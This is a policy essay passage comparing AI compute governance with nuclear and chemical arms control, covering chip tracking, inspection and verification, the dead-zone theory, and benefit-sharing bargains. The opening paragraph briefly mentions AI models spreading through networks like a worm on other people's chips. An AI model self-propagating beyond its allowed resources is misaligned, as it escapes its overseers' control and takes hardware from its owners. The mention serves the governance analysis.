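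The reply thus covers only harms that grow with the scale of use, and some harms do not. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a new pathogen, where one user can obtain the design and pass it on. They also mention models that might spread through computer networks like a worm, running on other people's chips. They therefore argue that rules on the use of AI cannot replace rules on its development.

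The number of chips needed is also falling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30 per cent a year, which accounts for only a twofold drop. Most of the rest must have come from smaller models, better software and competition on price, which chip controls don't restrict. Free programs now let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no cloud company can monitor them.

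Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, concludes that regulators should build checks into the chips that run models, because restricting the models themselves drives users to unmonitored channels. These checks would address inference directly, but they would not cover the chips people already own, which are numerous enough to run a great many small model copies for years. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware is a problem for the transition.

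### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues set out the case for treating compute like uranium by comparing how each is produced and used. Miners dig up ore, mills process it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into low- or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long and expensive, and governments could monitor both at several points.

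The paper credits the nuclear controls with keeping the number of nuclear states low and with helping to prevent any act of nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years. It suggests that governments could track chips from factory to data centre with serial numbers, tamper-proofing and inspections. It also notes that the comparison is imperfect, because enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable AI model, and because the nuclear rules grew piecemeal out of crises and so offer no complete plan to copy.

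Progress toward a weapon is also easier to measure for uranium than for AI. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has had about 98 per cent of the work needed to reach weapon grade, and engineers can calculate the remainder with a formula. No formula shows how far a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is from being able to help make a pathogen. A government can therefore set a breakout time for uranium and plan around it, but it would have to guess the equivalent for a model.

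*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, rejects the comparison altogether. It argues first that AI is far more general than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and matters to governments mainly because of the bomb. But chemistry is a general technology too, and thousands of ordinary factories fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Generality did not prevent controls on chemicals, though it weakened them for bulk chemicals such as phosgene and chlorine. If AI follows the same pattern, the rules will be loosest on the chips and models that most people use.

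The AI Frontiers commentary also objects that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that its suppliers can keep from others. Sastry and colleagues call compute excludable in the narrower sense that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. The commentary's objection concerns whether chip holders as a group can keep a determined state from getting any chips, and it cites smuggling and Chinese firms that may catch up.

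The smuggling evidence supports the commentary, but the remaining gap in computing power between countries does not suggest that the controls are worthless. Gomes cites Epoch AI data from 2025 that put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15 per cent in China, though export controls are only one cause of that gap. Fissile material would also fail the commentary's test, since three governments under safeguards produced their own. Nuclear controls made the material slow, costly and risky to produce, and chip controls might have the same effect even if some chips get through.

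AI Frontiers also describes the IAEA system as essentially an export cartel. That description fits the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group better than the IAEA, which inspects material that states make for themselves, as it did in Iran. The commentary's more damaging point is that a state has much less reason to stockpile controlled chips if models a few months behind the leaders are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armed forces. Uranium has no equivalent, because nobody gives away older nuclear weapons.

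The last objection is that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other governments behave, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This difference is real, but a ban can cover a technology without a sharp threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits both a perfume bottle of Novichok and an arsenal of a thousand tonnes, though they differ enormously in military value.

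Because the value of compute rises gradually with quantity, partial control is also more worthwhile for chips than for plutonium. A state that loses half of its 80 kg of plutonium still has enough for five bombs, while a country with half the chips takes twice as long over each training run or serves half as many users. The difficulty is deciding how much compute is too much, since nobody can identify an amount at which a country becomes an AI power. AI Frontiers accepts that a superintelligent system might create such a threshold by giving its maker a lasting lead, but considers the idea unproven. The strictest compute proposals are designed for that possibility.

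### Could inspectors manage it?

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asks whether inspectors could verify compliance with rules on large AI training runs if governments agreed to them. He reviews the records of non-proliferation treaties, US-Soviet and US-Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest inspection system in wide use had no known major failure. He concludes that, with certain preparations, the main foreseeable difficulties with AI would be no worse than those governments have already managed.

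On secrecy, Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so states should be able to tell rivals where their data centres are. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would take about as much money and disruption as states accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. On politics, he finds that every strong inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, and American and Soviet inspectors visited sites for intermediate-range missiles before sites for long-range ones.

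The strongest non-proliferation system combines ordinary safeguards with the Additional Protocol, but Baker himself calls its ability to find secret weapons work nearly untested. No state is known to have tried to build a hidden enrichment or reprocessing plant while the protocol applied. Where it did not apply, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. He also finds that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a safeguarded plant, but Iraq came close when it began work on using its declared reactor fuel in a bomb.

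Another limit is that verification worked in North Korea and Iran only until the governments shut inspectors out of the key sites. A state that left a compute agreement would keep its chips and all the model weights it had trained.

Baker's conclusion also depends on developing secure ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets, and on setting up a modest inspection system that governments could expand quickly. More than three years later, on-chip metering has no working prototype, and no international inspectorate checks how data centres use their chips. His argument is best read as claiming that this work would not be futile. He leaves open whether states would want such a treaty, and thinks they would currently sacrifice less to control AI than they did to control nuclear weapons.

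### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) gives a reason to doubt the assumption behind Baker's point about secrecy, that opening a data centre is like opening a missile base. It explains the success or failure of arms control partly by two properties of the technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, states need closer monitoring to catch cheats. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, closer monitoring reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

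States can control a technology whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart if it has few uses, because they can let inspectors in without revealing much else. They can also control a widely used technology if the military version is easy to recognize from a distance, as a battleship is next to a cargo ship. Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone, where monitoring is either too weak to trust or too revealing to accept.

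Of the 24 military technologies used to test the idea, five were in the dead zone for at least part of their history, including cyber weapons, drones and biotechnology. Of those five, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

Their account of rockets shows how a technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces, but Soviet space launchers and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s both sides kept missiles in underground silos and launched spacecraft from well-known sites with much larger rockets. Each side could tell missiles from space launchers by satellite, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. The civilian and military uses of satellite technology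 became harder to tell apart, since a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite for repairs could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe place fissile material production among technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but which have few uses overall. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 called the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". But a nuclear plant is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector there learns little about tanks or car factories. Military and civilian uses of chemicals are equally hard to tell apart. Armies used chemical weapons for only a few specialised tasks, but chemicals are used throughout civilian industry, so chemical firms pressed for inspection rules that protect trade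 secrets.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because its purpose is hidden in software and both armies and businesses will use it for almost everything. Compute would probably fall there too. Their study excludes components such as microprocessors, but they say most of the excluded technologies would also be widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish.

Inspectors enforcing a limit counted in FLOP would not need to know whether a model is for a hospital or an army, because any undeclared training run above the limit would break the rule. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked the same way. A stockpile of more than 300 kg of enriched uranium was a breach, whatever Iran meant to do with it. Inspectors would still have to tell a large training run from other heavy computing, but that is a narrower task than judging intentions.

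Integration remains the larger obstacle, and the history of rockets suggests one remedy. States could confine large training runs to registered sites used for nothing else, so that inspections would reveal less about other work. Governments would then have to do their secret computing elsewhere, and rivals would want to know what was running there.

### What states got in return

Governments accepted inspection of their nuclear and chemical industries partly because they received benefits in return. Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to help each other develop it. The treaty allows them to produce fissile material as long as they let inspectors check it. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, whose governments receive reactor fuel and agree not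 to enrich uranium themselves.

Inspections sometimes benefited the country being inspected. Vaynman and Volpe found that in 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets. The same officials recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, giving the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

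The chemical bargain is more equal than the nuclear one. Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention gives up the weapon, including the United States and Russia, which had the largest declared stocks, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep theirs. Members of the chemical convention can also buy Schedule 2 chemicals from each other, but may not sell them to non-members. Still, the complaints about the Australia Group show that a government that accepts controls may later decide the other side has not kept its side of the bargain.

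O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), a proposal Hatz describes, copies the nuclear bargain most directly. Its name comes from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member states would commit to regulate the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and together withhold essential inputs from states that stay out. Hatz also reports the criticism that a club of advanced countries could widen the gap between rich and poor states, as critics say the nuclear regime has done.

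The offer of access to computing would have to be better than what non-members can get anyway. According to figures Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs, so many governments would value that access. But they can already download capable open-weight models for free without signing anything, whereas those that need a reactor have no similar alternative.

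Renting out computing would come closest to the nuclear fuel deals. A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so its supplier keeps some influence. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at once and see how much computing the customer uses, whereas chips work for years after delivery and downloaded weights work indefinitely. Gomes suggests that subsidised, monitored cloud services could keep more users within reach of auditors. A government that fears dependence on foreign companies would find this less attractive.

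China has its own cloud companies, so it needs a different inducement. The mutual warning that War on the Rocks proposes resembles what West Germany and the Soviet Union gained from inspections. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until they agree on what stability would mean.

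The United States could also offer chips, but none of the conditions it attached to H200 sales required China to declare or limit its training runs.
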